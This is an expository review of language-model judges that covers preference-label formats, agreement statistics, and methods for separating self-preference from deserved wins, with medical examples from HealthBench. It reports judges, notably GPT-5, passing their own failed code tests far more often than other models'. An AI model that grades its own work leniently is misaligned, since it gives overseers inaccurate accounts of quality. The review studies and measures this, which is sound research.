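# Self-preference in language-model judges and the transfer of their preference labels to new datasets and to medicine

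## How do language models label preferences, and why might the labels fail elsewhere?

A judge is a language model that evaluates answers written by people or other models. Most often, it decides which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and the recorded decision is called a preference label. Developers use these labels to rank models and to train new ones. People can also provide the labels, and once provided nearly all of them, but human labeling is slow and expensive.

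The best-known early attempt to replace human labels was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which used a language model's labels to train an assistant to avoid harm. The researchers gave the model each pair of answers as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, such as choosing the less harmful answer. This produced 182,831 comparisons. For helpfulness they still relied on people, who made 135,296 comparisons. They called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reported that on three text-generation tasks, people preferred models trained on AI labels about as often as models trained on human labels. It also found that AI labels could improve a model even when the labeller was only the same size as the model being trained, though this does not show that those labels were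 as good as human ones.

Around the same time, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made an early systematic comparison of model judges with human voters. The field took much of its vocabulary from this paper, along with its most quoted number, an 85% agreement rate between GPT-4 and people. What that number covers is important for anyone who wants to use a judge on, say, medical questions.

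### One medical question, three formats

HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria that clinicians wrote. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one of its questions, "which postpartum depression meds can i buy", as an example, along with a reply that we will call answer A. Answer A says there are many medications, recommends speaking to a doctor, midwife or health visitor, lists symptoms to look out for, and says treatment may be self-help, talking therapy or antidepressants, depending on severity. Suppose another model gives answer B, which says the user can't simply buy antidepressants because they need a prescription, names sertraline as a common first choice, and recommends getting urgent help today if the user has thoughts of harming themselves or the baby.

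In pairwise comparison, the judge reads the question with both answers and names the better one or declares a tie. It might well pick B, which at least addresses the part about buying. The format suits answers of similar quality because the judge sees both, but it scales badly, from 45 pairs for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred.

Direct scoring takes one answer at a time. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge rate a response from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", reasoning first and then giving a single integer. Answer A might get a 7 and answer B an 8. This is cheaper than comparing answers in pairs, but it combines three different qualities into one number and can miss small differences between answers. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's scores into comparisons, which matched its pairwise verdicts 97% of the time when ties were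 excluded, but only 70% when they were included.

The wording of the scale matters too. DeLucia and colleagues used the same judge, Llama 3.3 70B, to look for incomplete answers in HealthBench with a three-point scale about missing content and a five-point scale about potential harm. The judge detected 4% of the answers that fell short of the clinicians' criteria with the three-point scale and 27% with the five-point scale. The cut-offs also differed, so wording alone does not explain the gap.

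Rubric-based evaluation replaces the overall impression with a list of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the list for the postpartum question has four criteria:

- says that antidepressants need a prescription (5 points)
- tells the reader to get urgent help for thoughts of self-harm (5 points)
- mentions talking therapy (3 points)
- recommends a dose without advising contact with a clinician (minus 6 points)

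Answer A meets only the criterion on therapy and gets 3 points. Answer B meets the two on prescriptions and urgent help and gets 10. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) give the prompt they used for HealthBench in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The judge sees the conversation and one criterion, but not the points, then explains its decision and returns true or false. When a criterion has negative points, the judge should return "false" for a good answer. This is easy to get wrong, so the prompt includes two worked examples. The obvious drawback of the format is that it needs a list of criteria, and HealthBench has 48,562 different ones.

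Any of these prompts can also include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, with the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve such problems on its own, but the wrong solution in the prompt misled it. When they had it write its own solution first and added that to the prompt as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20 trials.

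### From a verdict to a trained model

A pairwise verdict is already a preference label. If the judge gives scores or rubric points instead, the answer with the higher total is preferred, and ties are usually discarded. The dataset keeps only the prompt, the preferred answer (B, in the example) and the rejected one (A), so someone who uses it later can't tell whether B won for its emergency advice, for naming a drug or for being short.

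A label can reflect some of the judge's uncertainty. Bai and colleagues recorded the probabilities their model gave to options A and B, and found that training on these worked much better than training on zeros and ones. When the model reasoned step by step before choosing, the probabilities were close to 0 or 100%, and limiting them to between 40 and 60% gave better results.

The simplest use of labels is a ranking: count how often each model wins. A ranking that allows for the strength of the opponents usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the scores r of two answers into a probability:

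P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

B wins half the time if the scores are equal, 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and 88% of the time if it leads by two. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. To rank models, researchers fit one score per model, choosing the scores that make the recorded wins most probable.

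*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains how developers use the same formula to train a reward model. Here r is the output of a neural network, commonly a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The network takes the prompt and an answer as input, and training adjusts it until the preferred answers in the data tend to score above the rejected ones. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a second model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for diverging too far from its initial version.

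Direct preference optimisation does not use a reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the model being trained, replacing r with a measure of how much more probable that model makes an answer than a frozen earlier copy does. Training widens the gap in this measure between the preferred and the rejected answer. Another method uses no stored labels and has the judge score answers during training. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, it outperformed the usual method, which uses a reward model.

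Whichever route developers take, training amplifies errors in the labels. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over its comparisons and still misdirect training, because the new model moves towards the answers that the reward model overrates. Many of those answers will be unlike anything in the original data.

### What 85% agreement means

MT-Bench, the test set behind the 85% figure, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and humanities and social science. Six models, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

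These figures exclude ties, and they count a verdict as a tie if it flipped when the answers swapped places, which leaves 859 of 1,343 votes. When all votes are included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but people often disagreed. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models being compared, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for mismatched ones. The models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy to judge.

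Some agreement is luck. Two labellers who flip coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: it takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement to expect by chance from how often each labeller picks each option, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. Take 100 comparisons in which two labellers agree 80 times:

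| | Both choose A half the time | Both choose A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 40 | 80 |
| Both pick B | 40 | 0 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6 | (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ −0.11 |

Raw agreement is the same in both columns. In the right-hand one, though, the labellers never once agree that B is better.

Kappa can be low even when ratings mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their bounds, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one measure and about zero on two others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes most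 such low values to violations being so rare that a few disagreements greatly reduce kappa.

A low kappa on skewed data is partly an artefact of the skew, but high raw agreement on such data does not show that the judge can spot the rare case, which may be the only one that matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both kappa and raw agreement, which seems the sensible minimum. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that if the correct verdicts are known, a judge should be measured by how often it gets each kind of case right, not by its consistency with another labeller.

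Randomizing the order of the answers often avoids this skew in pairwise labels. Answer A should then be the better one about half the time, and 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.7. The labels are skewed when A always comes from the new model and B from a weak baseline, or when nearly every answer meets nearly every criterion in a rubric-based evaluation.

### Biases that come with the format

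Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for it using pairs of very similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. If the verdict flips, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends calling a tie or sending the case to a person.

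Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour an answer for its length regardless of its content. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. More recently, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction of the bias varies, with three judges leaning towards longer answers, a Claude model leaning slightly towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o close to neutral. Among judges that handle images as well as text, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length bias was a bigger problem than position bias.

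Bandwagon bias is a tendency to side with whatever the prompt presents as the majority view, for example by including a claim that most readers preferred A. It matters in practice when judges see one another's votes, as in some panels and debates.

### When a label misleads

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct for a judge that favours certain authors. Zheng and colleagues observed that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They said they had too little data to determine whether this was a real bias. Distinguishing self-preference from a deserved preference requires separate measures.

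A judge could easily have such a bias and still reach 85% agreement with people. Six models make 15 pairings, and GPT-4 is in five of them. Suppose GPT-4, as the judge, wrongly awards itself one extra win in every ten comparisons that involve its own answers, and is otherwise unbiased. Its win rate goes up by ten points, enough to change a ranking, while overall agreement with people falls by about three points, which would be easy to miss.

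Pombal and colleagues recently found a starker case. They had GPT-5 judge whether programs pass their unit tests, which can be checked by running the code. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark the test as passed if it had written the program itself as if an unrelated model had. This ratio is not adjusted for how hard the failures were to spot. Both figures can be true because 20 times a very small error rate is still a small error rate.

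An outside judge, one that wrote neither answer, can't favour its own text, but it can still apply the wrong standard of quality in a new domain. In the postpartum example, a judge with a general chat standard might like answer A for its breadth and its list of symptoms. A clinician might care mainly whether the reader learns when to seek urgent help, and strongly prefer B. MT-Bench could not have revealed this disagreement, since it has no medical category and its voters were not acting as clinicians. Zheng and colleagues write that they largely neglected safety and combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure of helpfulness. Their 85% is an average over those questions and voters, so it doesn't show whether the judge would be as accurate on data nobody has checked it on.

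Even within medicine, agreement with clinicians can overstate how well a judge evaluates answers, because the two may give the same label for different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues took medical answers that both a judge and a clinician had marked as incomplete, and used GPT-5 Mini to compare the stated reasons. The reasons identified the same core omission in only 24.6% of cases. In one mismatch, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge's stated reason was a missing list of conditions that rule out exercise. A developer who used the judge's reasons to rewrite the answer would leave out the clinician's warning.

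## How can self-preference be told apart from a deserved preference?

A judge that keeps choosing its own answers may be biased, or it may just write better answers than its rivals. Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell which explained GPT-4's extra wins. Researchers have since proposed several measures to separate bias from answer quality, but the result can depend heavily on the measure used. For example, the smallest model in a series can look like the most biased judge of the series on one measure and unbiased on another.

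The simplest measure is the own-answer win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, calculated it for 11 open-weight models on tasks with checkable answers: 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and a set of Python programming tasks (MBPP+). Every judge compared its answers with those of the same seven opponents, in both orders. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer 55% of the time, but the rate depended on the opponent. It was 86% against Mistral-7B, a small model, and 16% against GPT-4o. Across the 11 judges, the win rate had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of problems the judge could solve, so ranking judges by this measure comes close to ranking them by how good they are at maths. For the same reason, *The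 Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of that answer.

### Subtracting the wins a judge deserves

The obvious correction is to subtract the win rate that reference verdicts give the same answers. Zheng and colleagues did this when they compared GPT-4's verdicts on itself with people's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the resulting difference into two parts:

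bias = (1 − a) × u − a × m

Here a is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better than the opponent's, u is the probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and m is the probability that it does not pick its own answer when that answer is better. The first product is unearned credit and the second is unrecognised merit.

Suppose a judge's own answers are better on 60 of 100 questions. It chooses its own answer with probability 0.9 on those 60 and with probability 0.5 on the other 40. On average it chooses its own answer 54 + 20 = 74 times, when it should do so 60 times, so its bias is 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14. This is the 0.20 added by choosing its own answers when they were not better, minus the 0.06 lost by rejecting them when they were.

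A judge can get a large score on this measure even if authorship has no effect on its choices. A judge that flips a coin picks its own answer in 50 of 100 comparisons, however good its answers are. If its answers are better on only 10 questions, its bias score is +0.40, and if they are better on 90, it is −0.40. The measure will therefore tend to make weak models look biased toward their own answers and strong models look biased against theirs.

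Looking only at u avoids some of this trouble because it leaves out deserved wins. Chen, Wei and colleagues call their version the harmful self-preference propensity. It measures how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and the opponent's is right. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73.5% on MMLU, well above its overall win rates of 55% and 52.5%. On both datasets, models that solved more problems tended to have a higher harmful self-preference propensity.

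Yet when exactly one of the two answers to a maths problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was correct about 97% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong when its opponent was right. The rarity of these cases also makes the 86% less reliable. It is an unweighted average over seven opponents, five of which give exactly 100%, while GPT-4o and Mistral-Small give 53% and 50%. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had only 20 cases in which this judge was wrong and its opponent right, and it gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54%. They averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting verdicts, so the 54% is not strictly comparable with the 86%.

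A deeper problem with u is that a model that got a question wrong is likely to judge answers to it poorly. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that the models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. A judge that mistakes a wrong solution for a correct one may choose it regardless of who wrote it, and a judge that is guessing will choose it half the time.

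### Questions without an answer key

Most of what judges evaluate can't be checked by running code or comparing numbers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the answer key with a panel of three outside judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). It used 500 prompts each from AlpacaEval (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) and a German-to-English translation set. It measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them.

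One of their comparisons shows why a reference is needed. The panel gave Qwen2.5-72B's answers a 54.5% win rate over those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, which was too low by the panel's standard but would look like slight self-preference if compared only with the 50.0% that Llama gave Qwen on the same pairs.

The measure is based on the Bradley-Terry formula with an added bias b. If the judge's own answer is better than its rival by d, the judge picks it with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b)). For an unbiased judge, b is zero. The measure is the average gap between the judge's probability and an unbiased judge's. For the same bias, this gap is smaller when the answers are far apart in quality. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 percentage points if the answers are equally good, but less than 2 if the judge's own is already 3 ahead. Scores from close and lopsided pairings therefore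 shouldn't be compared directly.

The formula also doesn't account for judges that can't tell good answers from bad, so it counts any difference from the panel as bias. This matters for one of the main conclusions of *Beyond the Surface*, that larger models favour themselves less. With Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had a bias of 2.1. A model with half a billion parameters will lose most comparisons with one of 70 billion. If the panel gave the smaller model 8% of the wins, and that model judged by flipping a coin, it would give itself about 50% and have a bias score of about 42.

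Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, relied on people instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers, and three trained annotators rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then scored the answers as judges. A regression splits each of these scores into parts:

judge's score = leniency + β × human rating + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a model from its family did)

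The full version also has a constant for each quality and an error term. Leniency raises all of a judge's scores, so accounting for it separately keeps it from being mistaken for self-preference. β measures how closely the judge follows the annotators, and γ measures self-preference. With β at 0.8, γ at 0.25 and no leniency, an answer that annotators rated 0.5 would get 0.40 if another developer's model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

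Self-preference was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, which especially underrated how faithful its own answers were to the source material. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small in absolute terms, but average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.02 apart, which is about the size of the bias.

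It is less clear how much of γ reflects authorship. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, γ was larger for factual correctness than for other qualities, as expected if judges can't detect their own factual errors. The regression also has no term for any quality in each author's answers that the annotators missed. If GPT-4o's answers were better than their human ratings suggest, and every judge scored them accordingly, GPT-4o's high scores for them would still count as self-preference. To guard against this, Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores from models outside the judge's family in place of human ratings, and got similar results. They also note that the regression assumes people and judges have the same preferences in other respects, such as length.

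*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) included a term for the author in its regression and had models judge selections of story ingredients instead of written answers. Ten recent models each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a list of 200. All ten then scored the 300 selections without being told which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score than the rest. GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the judge's severity and the selector's quality, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores.

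An average near zero doesn't show that all ten judges are free of self-preference, though. When the regression let self-preference differ by judge, it again found no significant average effect, but it found large differences between judges. A list of ready-made ingredients also contains none of the wording by which a model might recognise its own work.

### Changing the author and keeping the question

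Roytburg and colleagues dealt with the difficulty of the question directly. Their control works like this:

1. Take a question on which the reference verdict says that the judge's answer is worse than an opponent's.
2. Have the judge compare the two answers in both orders, and record the average probability it gives to its own.
3. Find other models whose answers to the same question were also worse than that opponent's.
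4. Put one of these stand-in answers in place of the judge's own, change nothing else, and record the probability again. If there are several stand-ins, average them.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, average the differences over all the questions, and test whether the result is above zero.

If a judge errs only because the question is hard for it, it should choose the stand-in about as often as its own answer, so only the difference between the two rates can be due to authorship. In the example above, the judge chose its own worse answers with probability 0.5. If it chooses other models' equally poor answers with probability 0.45, the difference is 0.05, which over 40 questions accounts for 2 of its 20 unearned wins. It would have given the other 18 to any author with an equally poor answer, so replacing the judge with an equally weak outside judge would not make the labels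 much more accurate.

The method can reverse the order of the judges. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and panel verdicts from *Beyond the Surface*, including those for the Qwen2.5 series on AlpacaEval with Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent:

| Judge | Backs its own worse answer | Backs a stand-in's worse answer | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
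| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model showed 41.7 points of apparent bias, but it was effectively choosing at random. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but a higher share of those mistakes favoured their own answers.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with 16 models on nine datasets. They conclude that in 37,448 evaluation pairs only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeded the control, and they attribute the rest to the judges' uncertainty. The 10.4% is a share of the judges' support for their own worse answers (the 0.5 in the example), not of the net bias of 0.14. It also matches a simple average over the 50 combinations of judge and dataset that did not involve news summaries, where judges that were harder on themselves than on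 others offset judges that were easier on themselves. Of all 54 combinations, 28 still had a statistically significant excess and 21 had an excess of zero or less. So the control removes most of the apparent bias on average, but leaves some in about half the cases.

Much of the remaining self-preference is on MMLU, mostly in large models. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest excess, favoring its own wrong answers 23 points more than those of stand-ins. The excess was 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 17 points for Qwen2.5-32B. Roytburg and colleagues found this surprising for multiple-choice questions with a fixed answer key, and suggest that the models may have come to prefer certain ways of arguing during their later training.

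The control also makes it less clear that a popular remedy, having judges reason before giving a verdict, reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, with Qwen2.5-7B's rate on MATH500 falling from 57% to 19%. In the rerun by Roytburg and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning raised that judge's excess on MATH500 from 9 to 19 points, and Qwen2.5-14B's from −3 to 18. On MMLU, the excess fell for all five judges they tested, even though four of them backed their own wrong answers more often with reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues describe the MMLU results as a rise in self-preference, which fits the raw rates but not the excess. These comparisons are not very firm, because the runs with and without reasoning covered different numbers of questions (785 and 70 for Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU).

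### Is the stand-in's answer equally bad?

The control requires only that the judge's own answer and the stand-in both lose to the same opponent, so the two can still differ in quality. For example, a program that fails a single unusual test and one that doesn't run at all both count as worse. If the stand-ins are better than the judge's own answers, the control hides self-preference, and if they are worse, it makes self-preference appear where there is none.

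The news-summary results are weak evidence for or against self-preference. GPT-4 favored its own worse summaries 18 points less than the stand-ins' worse summaries on one dataset and 23 points less on another, which looks like a strong bias against itself. But the stand-ins were Llama-3.1-405B, Hermes-3-405B and DeepSeek-V3, all large and newer models, so GPT-4 may have favored their summaries because they were better than its own.

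Roytburg and colleagues found that judges with high win rates tended to have stand-ins with high win rates (a correlation of 0.85). This suggests that the stand-ins are well matched on average, but it doesn't show that any particular pair of answers is. A judge that favours related models would also favour stand-ins from its own family, and so appear less biased towards itself, but they found that leaving those stand-ins out made only a marginal difference.

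The most informative check uses only stand-ins that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Without this restriction, a judge might prefer its own wrong solution just because it agrees with the final answer, whoever wrote it. Averaged over maths, knowledge and code, the restriction reduced the excess for Qwen2.5-72B from 13 points to 8, which suggests that part of it came from such agreement. The excess stayed at 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and rose from 4 to 13 for Llama-3.3-70B. It changed sign for three of the 11 judges, but all three had started near zero.

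Another check used only the two stand-ins closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The excess for Qwen2.5-32B then fell to about 4 points, with a standard error also of about 4 points. The excess for Qwen2.5-72B was still 8 points, with a similar standard error. The evidence that large Qwen models favour their own mistakes is fairly good, but the size of the effect depends on the choice of stand-ins.

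### Are the reference verdicts neutral?

A program or an answer key decides which answer is worse for maths, code and multiple-choice questions, while other models decide for open-ended tasks. The three outside judges on the panel in *Beyond the Surface* can still be wrong. Roytburg and colleagues found that pairs of them agreed with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68. On 100 AlpacaEval comparisons, the panel's majority matched human annotators 74% of the time. The overall win rates were close, at 66% from the panel and 63% from people, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate. These errors still affect the control, which depends on the right verdict for each question.

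Errors by the panel can look like self-preference. Suppose that the panel gets one comparison in ten wrong, at random, and that a judge's answers are truly better than the opponent's on 60 of 100 questions. The panel will mark 42 of the judge's answers as worse, including 6 that are actually better. If a stand-in's answers are better on 40 questions, the panel will mark 58 of them as worse, including 4 that are actually better. A perfect judge, which always picks the better answer, would prefer 14% of its own answers that were marked as worse and 7% of the stand-in's. The control would then show an excess of 7 points, even though the judge has no bias.

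This false excess grows as the judge outperforms its stand-ins by a wider margin, so it could explain part of the rise with model size on AlpacaEval. It can't explain the similar rise among Qwen models on MMLU, where an answer key determines which answer is wrong. The MMLU results are therefore better evidence of self-preference than those from open-ended tasks.

The control also leaves out answers of equal quality, where a small bias could easily decide the winner. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on such pairs. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by no more than 0.25 points out of ten. They then measured how often each judge chose its own answer both times when the pair was shown in both orders, and subtracted the rate at which it chose one designated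 answer from pairs by other models. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

The subtraction can't fully remove a judge's general preference for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. In a pair of answers by other models, either can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the rate of consistent verdicts, whatever the judge's taste. A judge that likes long answers and writes them would still seem to favour itself. The method also depends on the two scoring models being right about which answers are equal. Three experts who sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality agreed with the models on 79.8% of pairs, in a sample chosen to be difficult.

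## How strongly do recent judges favour their own answers, in general tasks and in medicine?

Most of the judges tested with the control that uses equally wrong answers date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges differ more than an average would show. On programming problems, GPT-5 grades its own broken code leniently and that of almost every other model strictly, while two Llama 4 models grade their own medical answers more harshly than those of other models.

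Both findings come from Pombal and colleagues, who had 12 models answer the same prompts and judge one another's answers: three Gemma 3 models, two Llama 4, three Qwen 3, two Claude 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B. They used rubric-based evaluation and began with criteria that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they turned each hidden unit test into a criterion, which gave 5,685 criteria for 177 problems.

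Their measure looks only at criteria that an answer fails. The overestimation rate O(j, g) is the share of author g's failures that judge j marks as passes. The overestimation ratio compares the judge's rate for itself with its rate for others:

overestimation ratio of j = O(j, j) / average of O(j, g) over unrelated authors g

A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and an average of 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. The average excludes models from the judge's own family, because favouring them would raise the average and hide self-preference.

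On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were clearly above it: Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30). GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but this was based on only 32 failed criteria, seven of which GPT-5 marked as passed. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges were clearly above 1. Six of them had ratios between 1.2 and 2.2, while GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 6 and GPT-5's was 20.

### A ratio of 20 from a judge that is right 97% of the time

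GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5, acting as the judge, marked 128 of these (38%) as passed. For programs by unrelated models, it marked an average of 1.9% of failed tests as passed, so the rate for its own programs was 20 times as high.

GPT-5 missed 38% of its own failures, which is a poor rate, but it had few failures to miss. Those 128 errors are about 0.2% of its roughly 68,000 verdicts, so they barely affect its accuracy. The ratio is also high because GPT-5 catches other models' failures so well. Gemma 3 12B is a far worse judge, but its ratio is only 0.97 because it passed about 60% of failed tests whoever wrote the program.

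GPT-5 writes better programs than the other models, so its remaining errors may be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had evaluated them. GPT-5's ratio was 14 among programs on which the judges were right 50–60% of the time, 15 in the next easier group and 7 in the one after that. It dropped to zero only among the easiest of its failures. The result for GPT-oss-120B is less stable. Its ratio was 1.1 in the 50–60% group and 2.0 in the next, both with margins of error that include 1, but it was 8 in a small group of even harder programs.

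A stricter check compares GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, on tests that both failed. The ratio was 12 against Qwen 3 235B, 7 against GPT-oss-120B and 5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These ratios are well below 20 but still large. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so this check doesn't fully equalise the difficulty. The margins of error are also too narrow, because they treat each test as independent. If GPT-5 wrongly judges that one of its programs works, it will probably mark every test the program fails as passed, so the 128 errors could come from a few programs.

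Self-preference also depends on the evaluation format. Pombal and colleagues ran the nine open-weight judges on IFEval in other formats and found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison than in rubric-based evaluation. Direct scoring showed about as much as rubrics. They suggest that a judge may identify its own answer more easily when another model's answer is next to it. The stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison is a concern for preference labels, which are usually made that way.

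### Other recent judges on general tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, came first in a ranking because of its own scores as a judge. *K-Bench* (2026) gave nine models 178 requests from working scientists and had three judges, two of them from among the nine, score the results with names removed. Sol finished 0.42 points out of ten ahead of Claude Opus 5, but it scored Opus 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did, and each of them put Opus first.

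A judge can also favour itself and still lower its own score. In *TraceDance* (2026), which tests how agents behave, Sol scored other models' responses 0.38 points low and its own 0.16 points low, a relative advantage of 0.22 points. But because Sol was a strict judge, its own pass rate was lower with Sol on the panel (27%) than without it (33%). Claude Opus 4.8 treated its own responses the same as other models' responses.

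Other tests of OpenAI models found little or no self-preference. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's scores for software tool calls with scores computed by a program. Its average error on its own output was +0.012, within the range of its errors on four other models. The exception was its scores for whether the calls came in the right order, which were 0.172 too high for its own output and at most 0.008 too high for any other model's.

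In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of following complicated instructions, GPT-oss-120B gave itself a pass rate 2.8 points higher than two other judges gave it. Its pass rate was also 3.9 points higher than theirs for Qwen3.5 4B, but 3.4 points lower for Claude Opus 4.6. It was lenient with weak models and hard on strong ones, and its own answers were among the weaker ones, so its higher score for itself does not look like self-preference.

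*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) corrected for both problems in a test of 11 models that handle images. Every model graded every model's conversations, and the analysis subtracted each judge's average leniency and each graded model's average score. All 11 still favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The most lenient judge gave scores that averaged 32 points higher than the strictest judge's, so leniency is a bigger risk than self-preference when comparing a single-judge benchmark's scores with those of another benchmark. Leniency matters less for a ranking, since it raises every model's score.

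### HealthBench, where no program can check the verdict

OpenAI released HealthBench, the source of the postpartum question, in 2025. Each of its conversations ends with a user's message that the model under test must answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its own Chinese benchmark with HealthBench, reports that models generated most of HealthBench's conversations and 262 physicians wrote the criteria. Half the conversations have 11 criteria or fewer.

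Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible, with negative results raised to zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their clinical assistant. A clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure is falling after a joint bleed. The answer mentions fluid resuscitation (7 points) but gives no dose for the clotting factor (0 of 8) and doesn't tell the clinician to call for help at once (0 of 10). A separate criterion deducts 10 points for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the score is zero.

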